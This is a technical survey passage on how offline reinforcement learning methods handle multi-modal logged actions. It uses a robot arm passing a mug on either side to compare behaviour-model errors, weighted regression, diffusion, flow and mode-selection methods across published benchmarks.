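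Datres and colleagues explain how a CVAE can lose modes even when its networks are flexible enough to represent them. If two modes are equally common, the latent code must carry at least 1 bit about the action to reproduce the choice between them. The training objective penalises this information, and if the penalty is too strong, the code no longer distinguishes the modes and the network can only output a compromise between them.

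Exact states rarely recur, so a model has to infer a state's second action mode from neighbouring states. If it treats too wide a neighbourhood as one state, actions that differ between states can look like several modes within one state.

### How a wrong estimate does harm

Offline methods use the behaviour estimate in several ways, and the Gaussian at the mug causes trouble in each of them.

Some methods sample candidate actions from the estimated behaviour policy and choose the one with the highest Q-value. Of ten candidates from the fitted Gaussian, about seven lie outside both clusters. Suppose each of these has a 5% chance of having a higher estimated Q-value than every supported candidate. The method then picks an unsupported action about 30% of the time. With 100 candidates, it does so 97% of the time. *GEM* describes this as a drawback of taking the maximum over a larger set. If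 the model instead misses a mode, the learner can never choose the actions in that mode.

Other methods penalise the learned policy for diverging from the estimate. The table compares a policy that reliably passes on the right with one that drives into the mug, both with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Learned policy | Divergence from the true β | Divergence from the fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
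| Passes on the right | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Drives into the mug | 62 bits | 2.6 bits |

With a limit of 3 bits, the fitted Gaussian rules out the safe policy and allows the crash. Tightening the limit to 2.8 bits would not change this. In the same state, the constraint is too strict for the safe policy and too loose for the crash, so no limit fixes both errors.

An estimate that is too narrow causes different problems. If the model captures only the left mode, the policy that passes on the right has a divergence of 289 bits from it. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) isolated the effect of narrowness by keeping a behaviour model's mean predictions at a level that earned 60% of the optimal performance and reducing only the predicted variance. As the variance approached zero, the divergence and the policy gradients exploded, and training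 became unstable.

Nair and colleagues observed a related problem when agents continued learning online after offline training. The behaviour models' likelihood fell as new data entered the buffer, and BEAR, which relies on such a model, improved very slowly. They suggest that the models could not represent the changing mixture and so made BEAR's constraint too conservative. The timing fits this explanation, but the experiment did not separate the effect of multi-modality from the general difficulty of fitting a changing dataset.

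Importance weights use the estimate as a denominator. To evaluate a new policy π from the log, one can multiply each logged reward by

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

Suppose every safe pass earns 1, and π is the policy that passes on the right. With the true β, right passes have a weight of 2 and left passes almost 0, so the estimated return is 1, which is correct. With the fitted Gaussian as the denominator, right passes have an average weight of 11.7 and the estimate is 5.9. Multiplying the weights over two such decisions in a row gives an estimate of 34. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects the one-step example, but in a larger task the error differs between states, so it may not cancel.

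Finally, some support constraints allow only actions whose estimated density exceeds a threshold. The fitted density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.24 at the modes, so any threshold low enough to allow the modes also allows the gap between them. A threshold of 0.3 allows actions between −0.75 and 0.75 and excludes more than 99% of the logged actions.

*GEM* uses a relative score instead of a fixed threshold. For each state, it standardises the candidates' log-densities and counts an action as poorly supported if its log-density is more than two standard deviations below their average. This makes scores comparable between states but does not change the order of the candidates within a state. With a single Gaussian as the behaviour model, the action at 0 would still have the best score, which is why the quality of *GEM*'s mixture model matters. *GEM*'s evaluation also uses this mixture model to measure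 support violations, so it would miss violations that come from the model's own errors.

### From model error to value error

A poor behaviour estimate can also corrupt Q-values, if the backup samples its next action from the estimate. Wei, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Residual Generative Modeling*, add this effect to the recursion for extrapolation error. Let ε_g(*a*|*s*) be the difference between the cloned probability and the true one. The value error at the next state then enters the current error through the term

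$$\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\big(\beta(a'|s')+\varepsilon_g(a'|s')\big)\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

where ε(*s′*,*a′*) is the error in the learned value. The true behaviour policy gives practically no weight to actions in the gap, so wrong values there do no harm. The fitted Gaussian gives them 51% of the weight. If their values are too high by 1 on average and all others are correct, the target one step earlier is too high by 0.99 × 0.51, or about 0.5.

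Wei and colleagues conclude that the value error scales with |A|η, where |A| is the number of actions and η is the largest error in any action's probability. They combine this with the known result that cloning errors can grow with the square of the episode length H, and conclude that the value error scales with |A|H². However, their theorem bounds the value error only from below, so it does not limit how large the error can get.

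A standard argument does give one for a related quantity, the difference between the values of the cloned policy and those of β. Replacing β with the clone changes the expected value of the next action by at most |A|η times the largest possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1, that value is 1/(1 − γ), and the change can recur at every later step. The total difference is therefore at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|A|\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

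With ten actions, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 990, although no value can exceed 100. The bound helps identify which quantities make the problem worse, but it is too loose to give a good estimate of the actual error.

Wei and colleagues' method, action-conditioned Q-learning (AQL), adds a second network that corrects the output of a variational autoencoder. Its actions were closer to the logged actions in mean squared distance than those of BEAR or BCQ. AQL was often among the best methods on nine simulated-robot logs, but its lower modelling error did not always produce a better policy. On the medium Walker log, its return was 1,764, compared with 2,717 for BEAR and 2,441 for BCQ.

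Squared distance is also a poor test of a multi-modal model. In the two-mode example, a model that always outputs 0, and so drives into the mug, has a mean squared error of 1.01. A perfect model that samples independently from β has a higher error, 2.02, because half of its samples land on the opposite side from the logged action.

### Averaging two good actions into a bad one

Weighted regression seems to avoid these problems because it needs no separate behaviour model. In reward-weighted regression, as *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) describes it, the learner fits a new policy to the logged actions by maximum likelihood and weights each action by its return. Advantage-weighted methods use exponentials of estimated advantages instead. The policy that both kinds of weighting aim for can have several modes, but a Gaussian policy still has to summarise them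 with one mean:

$$\mu(s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The sum is over the logged actions at or near state *s*. If passing on either side has the same value, the weights are equal and the mean is 0, however strongly the weighting favours high values. If the right side is better, the mean moves towards it, but only reaches 0.7, the inner edge of the right cluster, when that side has 85% of the total weight. With weights of e^Q, that takes a difference in value of about 1.7. The learned policy can therefore choose actions that aren't in the log, even though it was trained only on logged actions.

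*Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the cause in general terms. A maximum-likelihood projection avoids giving zero probability to actions in the target distribution, but does much less to avoid giving probability to actions outside it.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a task called Bidirectional Car. A car starts between two endpoints and earns the same reward for reaching either one in time. The action is a throttle between −1 and 1. Its sign sets the direction and its size determines the speed. The optimal action is always full throttle in one direction or the other. One log contains about equal numbers of trips to each end, and a control log omits all trips to the left.

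| Method | Trips to both ends | Trips to the right only |
|---|---|---|
| AWR | 0 | 96.3 |
| IQL | 15.7 | 100 |
| CQL | 42.3 | 100 |
| BCQ | 88 | 100 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 100 | 100 |

Deleting half of the successful behaviour improved four of the five methods. The control log is smaller and contains fewer good actions, so the second direction most likely caused the failures. IQL's result is especially informative because IQL trains its values only on logged actions, so a poor policy cannot corrupt them, but its weighted cloning can still average two good actions. In actor-critic methods with weighted cloning, such as AWAC, the value targets also use the policy's actions, so the same averaging can damage the values too.

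The new method proposes actions with a diffusion model and also changes how values are learned, so its perfect score does not measure the benefit of the diffusion model alone. Chen and colleagues also found mostly small gains on the standard D4RL tasks, which they attribute to those tasks lacking multiple optimal solutions.

### Why a softmax over discrete actions avoids averaging

With discrete actions, a policy usually has a softmax output, which assigns a separate score to each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the gripper has 16 numbered headings, and the operators choose headings 5 and 12 equally often. A softmax policy fitted by maximum likelihood gives each of these a probability of 50% and the others almost zero. It doesn't use the order of the headings, so it doesn't favour headings 8 and 9 for lying between the two.

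The policy may still drop a mode when it selects an action. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) tests this in a grid world with several goals and 250 expert trajectories to each. Every strong offline baseline reached exactly one goal, because it always took the highest-scoring action. Such a policy loses diversity, but it does not steer the agent toward an average of the goals. If reaching one goal earns the full reward, losing the others does not reduce reward until something blocks the route to that goal.

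Dividing continuous actions into bins gives the same protection for one motor, but not necessarily for several. Suppose two motors must turn in the same direction, and in the log both turn left half the time and both turn right the other half. A separate softmax for each motor correctly gives left and right a probability of 50% each. But if the policy samples the motors independently, they turn in opposite directions half the time, which never happens in the log. A softmax over joint actions avoids this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of motors.

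### How often the problem occurs

The failures above are severe, but most come from tasks designed to have two good answers. Datres and colleagues estimated the average number of modes in several robot datasets by clustering the action sequences that followed similar observations.

| Dataset | Modes, 10 actions ahead | Modes, 30 actions ahead |
|---|---|---|
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
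| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Tissue grasping, real robot | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The five simulated benchmarks are almost unimodal on average, although researchers have used them to evaluate policies designed for several modes. A few important states could still have more than one mode. If 3% of states have two modes and the rest have one, the average is 1.03, and that 3% could include every state in front of the mug. But ordinary regression, which predicts a single action, remained competitive on the simulated tasks, so such states do not seem to have determined the results there.

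On tissue grasping, regression averaged the two strategies and never succeeded. Another model collapsed to one strategy during training but still succeeded 85% of the time, so regression failed because it averaged the strategies rather than because it lost one of them.

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from 28 cloning benchmarks. With the same network designs, generative policies beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mainly ones that require high precision. They also replaced the generative policy's random samples with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had learned widely separated modes, averaging should have sharply reduced success, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on Kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task.

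A further experiment used new data collected from a deterministic policy, which removes any remaining choice between modes. The generative policy still did better than regression, at 72% against 64%, but the gap was smaller than on the original human data, where it was 78% against 58%. The variability of human actions may therefore explain part of the advantage, even without distinct modes.

Both studies mostly concern demonstrations of a single task. Logs for offline reinforcement learning often pool policies of different skill or from different stages of training, so separate modes may be more common in them, but the evidence for this is weaker. *DRIVE* (2026) shows examples from automated bidding where a squared-error model predicts a bid between two clusters, while the best bids lie inside the clusters. The six examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate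 how often it occurs.

*GEM* proposes a test for whole datasets. The test fits a mixture of Gaussians to the actions in each state, then measures how much worse the fit becomes with only the most heavily weighted component. A large gap shows that one component is not enough, but it does not prove that the modes are separate. A single flat or lopsided cluster may need several overlapping Gaussians, and dropping all but one would also produce a gap. To find cases like the mug, a test has to check whether actions between the components are unlikely.

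## Methods for learning from multi-modal data

When the logged data contains passes on both sides of the mug, a learner can fit a model that represents both, commit to one side, or avoid modelling the behaviour policy. All three approaches still have to produce a final policy, and several methods that handle the modes correctly during training average them at this last stage.

### Models that can represent several modes

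Fujimoto and colleagues built BCQ around a CVAE, which turns a state and a random code *z* into an action. During training, an encoder network sees the logged action and proposes a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the action from it. The loss is

$$\|a-\hat a(s,z)\|^2 + w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)$$

The second term keeps the encoder's codes close to the Gaussian noise that replaces them when the policy runs. To act, BCQ decodes ten random codes, adjusts each resulting action slightly, and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

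The weight *w* largely determines whether the model reproduces both modes. In the mug example, with logged commands near −1 and 1, a decoder that ignores the code and always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1.01, and the second term is zero. Distinguishing the two modes lowers the error to 0.01 but raises the second term to at least ln 2, or 0.69. Datres and colleagues derive an upper limit for *w* by dividing the loss of the collapsed model by the information needed to identify the mode. Here the limit is 1.01/0.69, or about 1.46. Above it, even a perfectly trained model cannot reliably reproduce the choice of side.

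In their navigation tests, no run above the ceiling identified the modes accurately enough, and several runs below it failed too. They note that ACT, a well-known method for cloning robot demonstrations, uses a default weight of 10, and they expect this to produce policies with one mode. (The 10 and the 1.46 belong to different losses, so one can't compare them directly.)

A mixture density network represents modes more explicitly. For each state it outputs the shares, means and widths of M Gaussians:

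$$\beta(a|s)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i(s)\,\mathcal N\big(a;\,\mu_i(s),\sigma_i(s)^2\big)$$

Maximum likelihood now works well at the mug, because two narrow components fit the log far better than one wide one.

Adversarial models don't need a density at all. Yang and colleagues feed their policy a state and random noise, so different noise can produce different modes. A second network D, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the log. The policy then minimises

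$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[\min_{j=1,2}Q_j\big(s,\pi(s,z)\big)\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\big(1-D(s,\pi(s,z))\big)\Big]$$

The first term favours high values, and the second favours actions that the discriminator wrongly classifies as logged. When the policy runs, it draws ten actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

In a continuous state space, each state usually has only one logged action, which is too little to estimate the full distribution of actions at that state. Yang and colleagues therefore sample the states for the generated actions independently of the states for the logged ones, so that the discriminator compares the two sets of state-action pairs as a whole. This method outperformed the usual state-by-state comparison on 11 of 16 logs and came close on the rest.

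### Selecting from diffusion candidates

Chen and colleagues, who designed the Bidirectional Car task, call their method selecting from behaviour candidates (SfBC). It clones the log with a diffusion model and leaves the choice between modes to a separate Q-function. Training takes a logged action *a*, mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, and asks a network to recover the noise:

$$a_t=\alpha_t\,a+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\|\hat\varepsilon(a_t,s,t)-\varepsilon\big\|^2$$

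The time *t* runs from 0 to 1 and sets the amount of noise. With their schedule, α = 0.95 and σ = 0.32 at *t* = 0.1, and α = 0.28 and σ = 0.96 at *t* = 0.5.

This is still regression with a squared error, so the network averages left and right when the noise is high, but much less so when little noise remains. Suppose the logged command is 1 and the noise is −0.5. At *t* = 0.5 the network's input is −0.20, which could have come from either side, so its prediction of the original command is close to 0. At *t* = 0.1 the input is 0.79, which almost certainly came from the right, so the prediction is close to 1. To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. The early predictions average the modes, but the later ones move the sample towards whichever mode it has drifted closer to.

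The target policy reweights the cloned one by value:

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\mu(a|s)\,e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$$

Here μ is the diffusion model and α is now a temperature setting. In evaluation, SfBC draws 32 candidates and takes the one with the highest Q-value. If the better mode makes up 5% of the actions in a state, all 32 candidates miss it with a probability of 19%, and if it makes up 1%, the probability is 72%. Candidate selection therefore somewhat favours common actions, although the formula for choosing among the candidates does not include this preference.

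Diffusion-QL, which Zhendong Wang, Jonathan Hunt and Mingyuan Zhou proposed in 2022, uses the diffusion model itself as the policy. Its loss is the cloning loss above minus a multiple of the Q-value of the generated action, so training can move probability towards a rare but valuable mode. The drawback is that gradients have to pass back through every denoising step.

### Flow Q-learning

Flow matching replaces gradual denoising with a velocity field. In Flow Q-learning, which Seohong Park, Qiyang Li and Sergey Levine introduced in 2025, one network learns to clone the log by moving noise *z* in a straight line towards a logged action *a*:

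$$x_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,a,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb E\,\big\|v(x_t,s,t)-(a-z)\big\|^2$$

If the noise is −0.5 and the logged command is 1, the halfway point between them is 0.25 and the target velocity is 1.5. To generate an action F(*s*,*z*), one starts at *z* and follows the learned velocity in a few small steps.

This network never sees a reward. A second network μ(*s*,*z*) learns to jump from noise to action in one step, while also seeking high values:

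$$\mathcal L_{\text{policy}}=\mathbb E\Big[-Q\big(s,\mu(s,z)\big)+\alpha\,\big\|\mu(s,z)-F(s,z)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The one-step network then selects an action using one noise sample and one forward pass, without comparing candidate actions. The value targets also use this network, so neither value training nor deployment requires many sampling steps.

Ordinary regression with a squared distance would average the two actions at the mug, because the same state has two conflicting targets. The one-step network avoids this because it also receives the noise *z*, and the flow assigns exactly one action to each pair of state and noise.

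A network that turns continuous noise into separated actions still has to cross the gap somewhere. Suppose the two clusters of commands end at −0.7 and 0.7, and the output changes by at most 5 per unit of noise. Crossing the gap then takes at least 0.28 units of noise, and with equally common modes about 11% of samples land in between. Getting that share down to 1% requires a slope of about 56. Datres and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off and measured it for a flow policy in four navigation tasks. On the tasks with two and four modes, the learned map was steep and success was 100% and 99%. On the two tasks with 16 modes the map was flatter, about half of the interpolated noise led to invalid routes, and success fell to 47% and 41%. The policy had nonetheless found all 16 modes in one task and 15 in the other. (Plain regression never succeeded on any of the four.)

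### The cost of sampling and of small datasets

Chen and colleagues timed SfBC on a single graphics card. The scores are averages over the D4RL locomotion and AntMaze logs.

| Denoising steps | Locomotion | AntMaze | Time for 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 22 s |
| 10 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 38 s |
| 15 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 50 s |
| 25 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 93 s |

At 15 steps, the policy makes about 20 decisions per second, which may be too slow for a robot that needs fast feedback. Running 20 simulations in parallel cut the time to 3.2 seconds per episode, but a single robot can't benefit from that. Fitting the behaviour model took 10.5 hours, compared with about half an hour for each round of value learning.

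Adversarial policies avoid repeated sampling. Yang and colleagues report about 9 hours of training for theirs and 13 for CQL, with similar memory use.

Flexible models can also overfit a small log. Since exact states rarely recur, a model can reproduce the log perfectly by predicting "right" at one position and "left" a millimetre further on. The model then has only one mode at each state, which leaves no alternatives to compare using the Q-function. Mixture models can also overfit by narrowing one component onto a single logged action, which can raise the likelihood without limit.

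OptiDICE, which clones the log with a Gaussian mixture, scored between 108 and 141 on three maze logs but close to 0 on three logs of a simulated hand turning a pen. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to mixture cloning, which they say can fail when a log is small and has many action dimensions. This is plausible for the log of human demonstrations, but another of the three pen logs came from a trained policy and is much larger, so size can't be the whole explanation.

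### Committing to one mode

A learner doesn't need to reproduce both ways past the mug if one good way is enough. *Learning on One Mode* (Wang, Jin and Montana, 2024) introduces LOM, a method based on this observation.

It first fits a mixture density network to the log and then freezes it. Next it learns a Q-function for the logged behaviour, using the next logged action in each training target instead of a maximum over actions. The value of a mode is the average Q-value of actions drawn from its Gaussian φᵢ, and LOM picks the mode with the highest value:

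$$Q_H(s,i)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\phi_i(\cdot|s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big],\qquad i^*(s)=\arg\max_i Q_H(s,i)$$

Finally, it draws actions from the chosen Gaussian and trains an ordinary single-Gaussian policy to imitate them, with larger weights for those that look better than the mode's mean:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\phi_{i^*}}\Big[e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}\log\pi(a|s)\Big],\qquad A(s,a)\approx Q(s,a)-Q\big(s,\mu_{i^*}(s)\big)$$

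Suppose the arm can pass the mug on the right (command +1, Q-value 1) or on the left (command −1, Q-value 0.8), and both are equally common in the log. Weighted cloning over the whole log with weights e^Q gives the right side 55% of the weight, so the mean command is 0.1 and the arm hits the mug. LOM discards the left passes before cloning, so its mean command stays near +1.

Wang and colleagues prove that always choosing the best mode does at least as well as the logged behaviour, and that exact weighted imitation does at least as well as choosing the best mode. These guarantees assume exact values and distributions. The implementation uses the Q-function of the logged behaviour throughout, which limits how well LOM can stitch together parts of different trajectories. For example, if the operators who passed on the right were slow afterwards, the right-hand mode gets a low value, even though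 a better policy would move faster after passing.

When two modes are about equally good, small errors in the Q-function may make the estimated best mode switch from left to right between neighbouring states. The final policy is a smooth network with one mean per state, so near such a switch its mean could still fall between the two modes.

The clearest test uses three simulated robot-arm tasks. For every state and set of four goals, the log contains one expert trajectory to each goal. Reaching one of the goals earns a reward of 2, and reaching any of the others earns 1.

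| Task | Cloning, one Gaussian | Cloning, mixture | AWAC | Weighted adversarial | Weighted CVAE | LOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 14.3 | 17.1 | 32.4 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 47.2 |
| Push | 11.8 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| Pick and place | 3.6 | 8.1 | 22.7 | 29.2 | 30.5 | 34.2 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 53% for LOM, which matches its gap to AWAC. LOM improves on the better of the two weighted generative models by between 6% and 12%. Methods that keep several modes can therefore get most of the benefit over AWAC, as long as they weight the modes by value. The tasks also suit LOM because one goal is clearly best, so a greedy choice never has to decide between goals of similar value.

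The mixture clone reproduced the four action clusters well but scored only 17 on the reaching task. A policy that picked one goal at random and stuck with it should earn about five eighths of the best goal's reward, or at least 29 points taking LOM's score as the standard. A likely reason for the gap is that the clone draws a new mode at every step and so keeps changing direction, in which case representing the modes accurately doesn't help much.

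On the standard D4RL locomotion logs, LOM scored highest or tied for highest in 12 of 15 cases. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots. The one-step method also estimates the value of the logged behaviour and improves on it once, so its value learning is the closest to LOM's.

| Log | One-step | CQL | TD3+BC | Weighted CVAE | LOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (one policy) | 74 | 58 | 64 | 75 | 79 |
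| Expert (one policy) | 102 | 100 | 105 | 103 | 105 |
| Medium-expert (two policies) | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Medium-replay (many policies) | 68 | 72 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
| Full-replay (many policies) | 67 | 88 | 80 | 75 | 92 |

LOM's lead over the one-step method is largest on full-replay data, as expected if modes matter. But its largest lead over the best competing method on any single log is on medium Hopper data (100.8 against 89.0), which came from one policy.

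On medium-replay logs, scores kept rising as the number of Gaussians increased to 20, though robots probably do not have 20 separate ways to move a leg in each state. Wang and colleagues found that extra Gaussians mainly narrow the range of actions that LOM imitates. With too few, the chosen Gaussian is wide and includes actions outside the data. Part of LOM's benefit may therefore come from restricting the policy to a small, well-valued region, whether or not there are other modes to discard. Wang and colleagues chose the number of Gaussians from five options between 2 and 20, and estimating it separately for each state would require a lot of computation.

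### Doing without a behaviour model

In-sample learning, pessimism and simple distance penalties all avoid fitting β. This protects the values they learn from a poor estimate of β, but does not always protect the actions they choose.

IQL is the clearest case. As Bidirectional Car showed, its usual final step, weighted cloning with a single Gaussian, still averages the modes.

In TD3+BC, the assumption comes from the penalty, which is the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. Averaged over the log, the penalty for a command *c* at the mug is *c*² + 1.01, so it is 2.01 for passing on the right but only 1.01 for hitting the mug. Accurate values can outweigh this difference of 1. With the method's usual weighting, values of 1 for a pass and −1 for a crash would favour the pass by about 5. But neither operator ever hit the mug, so the log can't correct the value of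 doing so. If the critic interpolates between the two good actions and gives the middle a value of 1 too, only the penalty separates the actions, and the arm drives into the mug.

CQL's penalty can lower the critic's values for actions between the modes. Its policy, usually a single Gaussian trained to maximise the Q-function, can then settle on one peak instead of averaging the modes. This isn't guaranteed, as CQL's weak result on Bidirectional Car showed.

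| Method | Final policy | With two good modes |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | best of several adjusted CVAE samples | can use either, if the CVAE kept both |
| SfBC | best of several diffusion samples | can use either |
| Diffusion-QL | diffusion model trained with values | can keep both |
| Flow Q-learning | one-step network with noise as input | can keep both |
| LOM | one Gaussian | keeps one deliberately |
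| IQL | one Gaussian, weighted cloning | averages |
| TD3+BC | one action per state | penalty pulls towards the average |
| CQL | one Gaussian | may settle on one |

### The argument for explicit cloning

Goo and Niekum (2022) argue in *Know Your Boundaries* that avoiding a behaviour model was a mistake. They say an implicit constraint is entangled with bootstrapping, so if training goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the penalty was too strong, too weak or based on bad value estimates. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, so one can train the behaviour model separately, freeze it, and use it to define exactly which actions count as supported.

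They support this with a result that puts many methods in one form. Subtracting a penalty *p*(*s*,*a*) from the Q-values, in training that also rewards entropy, is equivalent to keeping the policy close to a reference policy:

$$\pi_p(a|s)\;\propto\;e^{-p(s,a)}$$

If *p* is −log β, the reference is the behaviour policy β, and the method prefers common actions to rare ones. Setting *p* to zero wherever β exceeds a threshold and to infinity elsewhere gives a support constraint, which makes the reference uniform over the supported actions but requires knowing β.

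Action-restricted Q-learning (ARQ) clones the logged behaviour with a score-based model, closely related to the diffusion model in SfBC. Before value learning, it samples 30 actions for each logged state and drops those with a very low likelihood. The value targets use the K-th highest value among the remaining actions instead of always the highest, which limits overestimation. Sampling is slow, at about 90,000 samples an hour on the hardware used, but value learning can reuse the samples.

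The table gives total scores over the logs in each group. The first column is for sampling from the clone without using values. The next two are for policies that use the same ARQ values. One chooses among samples from the clone, and the other is a separate network trained by weighted cloning.

| Logs | Clone only | ARQ, clone's samples | ARQ, weighted cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (single, mixed and replay policies) | 639 | 947 | 1,000 | 1,007 |
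| Simulated hand (human and cloned) | 116 | 161 | 95 | 118 |
| Kitchen (human) | 170 | 204 | 126 | 160 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 121 | 327 | 416 | 378 |
| Robomimic (9 human logs, 2 replay logs) | 644 | 750 | 659 | 342 |

Explicit cloning did best on the human demonstrations. Across the first four groups, which all come from D4RL, IQL's total was 1,663 and ARQ's was 1,639. IQL never models β but did just as well overall, so calling it a "necessity" to model β is too strong.

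The gap to IQL on Robomimic is very large, but ordinary behaviour cloning scored 701, with the best checkpoint chosen afterwards. The human logs are mostly good demonstrations, so a method does well on them if it preserves what cloning provides. On the two Robomimic logs from an agent's replay buffer, the clone alone scored 29 and 19, and ARQ raised these scores to 82 and 60. BCQ's much simpler CVAE reached 91 and 75, also with the best checkpoint chosen afterwards.

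These results give little support to the objection that flexible models do poorly on small datasets. On the hand tasks, the score-based clone totalled 87 with human demonstrations, compared with 67 for ordinary cloning. With the larger "cloned" logs, it totalled 29, compared with 37 for ordinary cloning.

The two ARQ columns use the same values, so comparing them also tests the final policy fairly directly. Sampling from the expressive clone scored higher than weighted cloning on the hand, kitchen and Robomimic tasks, and lower on locomotion and AntMaze. The Robomimic difference comes largely from one log, tool-hang, where sampling from the clone scored 71 and weighted cloning scored 3. The clone already scored 70 on that log without using any values.

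The clone probably helped on tool-hang by fitting a precise task more accurately, rather than by representing several modes. When Pan and colleagues averaged a generative policy's samples on the same insertion task, success barely fell, which is evidence against widely separated modes.

### Whether the extra modes are what helps

In the comparison most relevant to offline learning, Chen and colleagues kept SfBC's value-learning procedure and changed only the behaviour model. The averages are over the same three locomotion robots.

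| Log | Diffusion | Gaussian | CVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (one policy) | 60 | 61 | 63 |
| Medium-replay (many policies) | 63 | 57 | 54 |
| Medium-expert (two policies) | 104 | 86 | 96 |

Diffusion did not help on data from one policy but did on data from several, as one would expect if the benefit were due to multiple modes in the data.

The individual results are less consistent. On medium-expert data for Walker, the Gaussian scored far below diffusion (72 against 110), but the CVAE matched diffusion. For Hopper, the Gaussian nearly matched diffusion (108 against 109), and the CVAE scored only 92. The models also differed in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the distribution's shape from the effect of how well each model fit the data. The behaviour model supplies the actions used in the value targets, so a better model may improve the value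 estimates as well as the final choice of action.

For the locomotion tasks, SfBC averages the four candidate actions with the highest Q-values, which Chen and colleagues found more stable than taking the best one. This suggests that the modes in these logs are not widely separated. In the mug example, such an average could easily combine left and right passes. Averaging would be unlikely to help if the best candidates regularly came from different modes.

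A diffusion-based method can perform well because of its other components. On AntMaze's medium maze with "play" data, SfBC scored 81 with diffusion and 80 with a Gaussian. Removing its planning step, which carries rewards back along logged trajectories, reduced the score to 35. The strong AntMaze results in the paper's main comparison are therefore weak evidence that diffusion helps.

Yang and colleagues kept their learning algorithm the same but replaced its flexible, noise-fed adversarial policy with a Gaussian one. The adversarial policy averaged 59 over 16 logs and the Gaussian averaged 46, but almost none of that difference comes from the locomotion logs.

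| Log | Noise-fed policy | Gaussian policy |
|---|---|---|
| Three mazes (planner with changing goals) | 51 | 10 |
| Locomotion, medium (one policy) | 60 | 58 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay (many policies) | 25 | 22 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert (two policies) | 71 | 72 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 61 | 53 |
| Pen, cloned (half human, half imitation) | 24 | 37 |
| Pen, expert policy | 131 | 118 |
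| Door, expert policy | 103 | 39 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the locomotion results to data from soft actor-critic agents, whose policies have one mode, so a Gaussian or even a deterministic policy can be enough. The maze logs come from a planner that steers the ball toward changing goals, so the ball may leave the same spot in different directions for reasons the log doesn't contain.

That explanation is convincing for medium data. For replay and medium-expert data, it also requires that the different policies rarely visit the same states. This is plausible because a state includes the robot's speed, so an expert that runs fast will seldom be in the same state as a half-trained agent that moves slowly. But Wang and colleagues call the replay logs highly multi-modal, and neither paper counts the modes within individual states.

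The maze evidence isn't conclusive either. Yang and colleagues plot the actions for one maze and show that the Gaussian policy missed two clusters that the flexible policy reproduced. But the plot pools actions from all positions, so it can't show how many modes there were at any one position. The largest gain in the table, 64 points, is on the door-opening log, which came from a single trained expert, so multiple modes are unlikely to explain it.

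Cloning studies compare policies without any value learning. In the nearly unimodal robot simulations that Datres and colleagues examined, generative policies sometimes did worse than plain regression and generally took longer to produce an action. For tasks where generative policies do better, Datres and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues, who attribute the advantage to the noise added during training and the supervision of each intermediate step. Both would help a network fit a precise action even if only one action were correct.

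Kitchen is the only benchmark these studies share. Its demonstrations had among the highest estimated mode counts of the simulated tasks, and ARQ gained 78 points on it by sampling from its behaviour-cloned policy. However, in Pan and colleagues' test, averaging samples barely lowered success on Kitchen either. Averaging could do more harm on an offline log with more suboptimal behaviour, but the existing results don't show that separate modes caused ARQ's gain.
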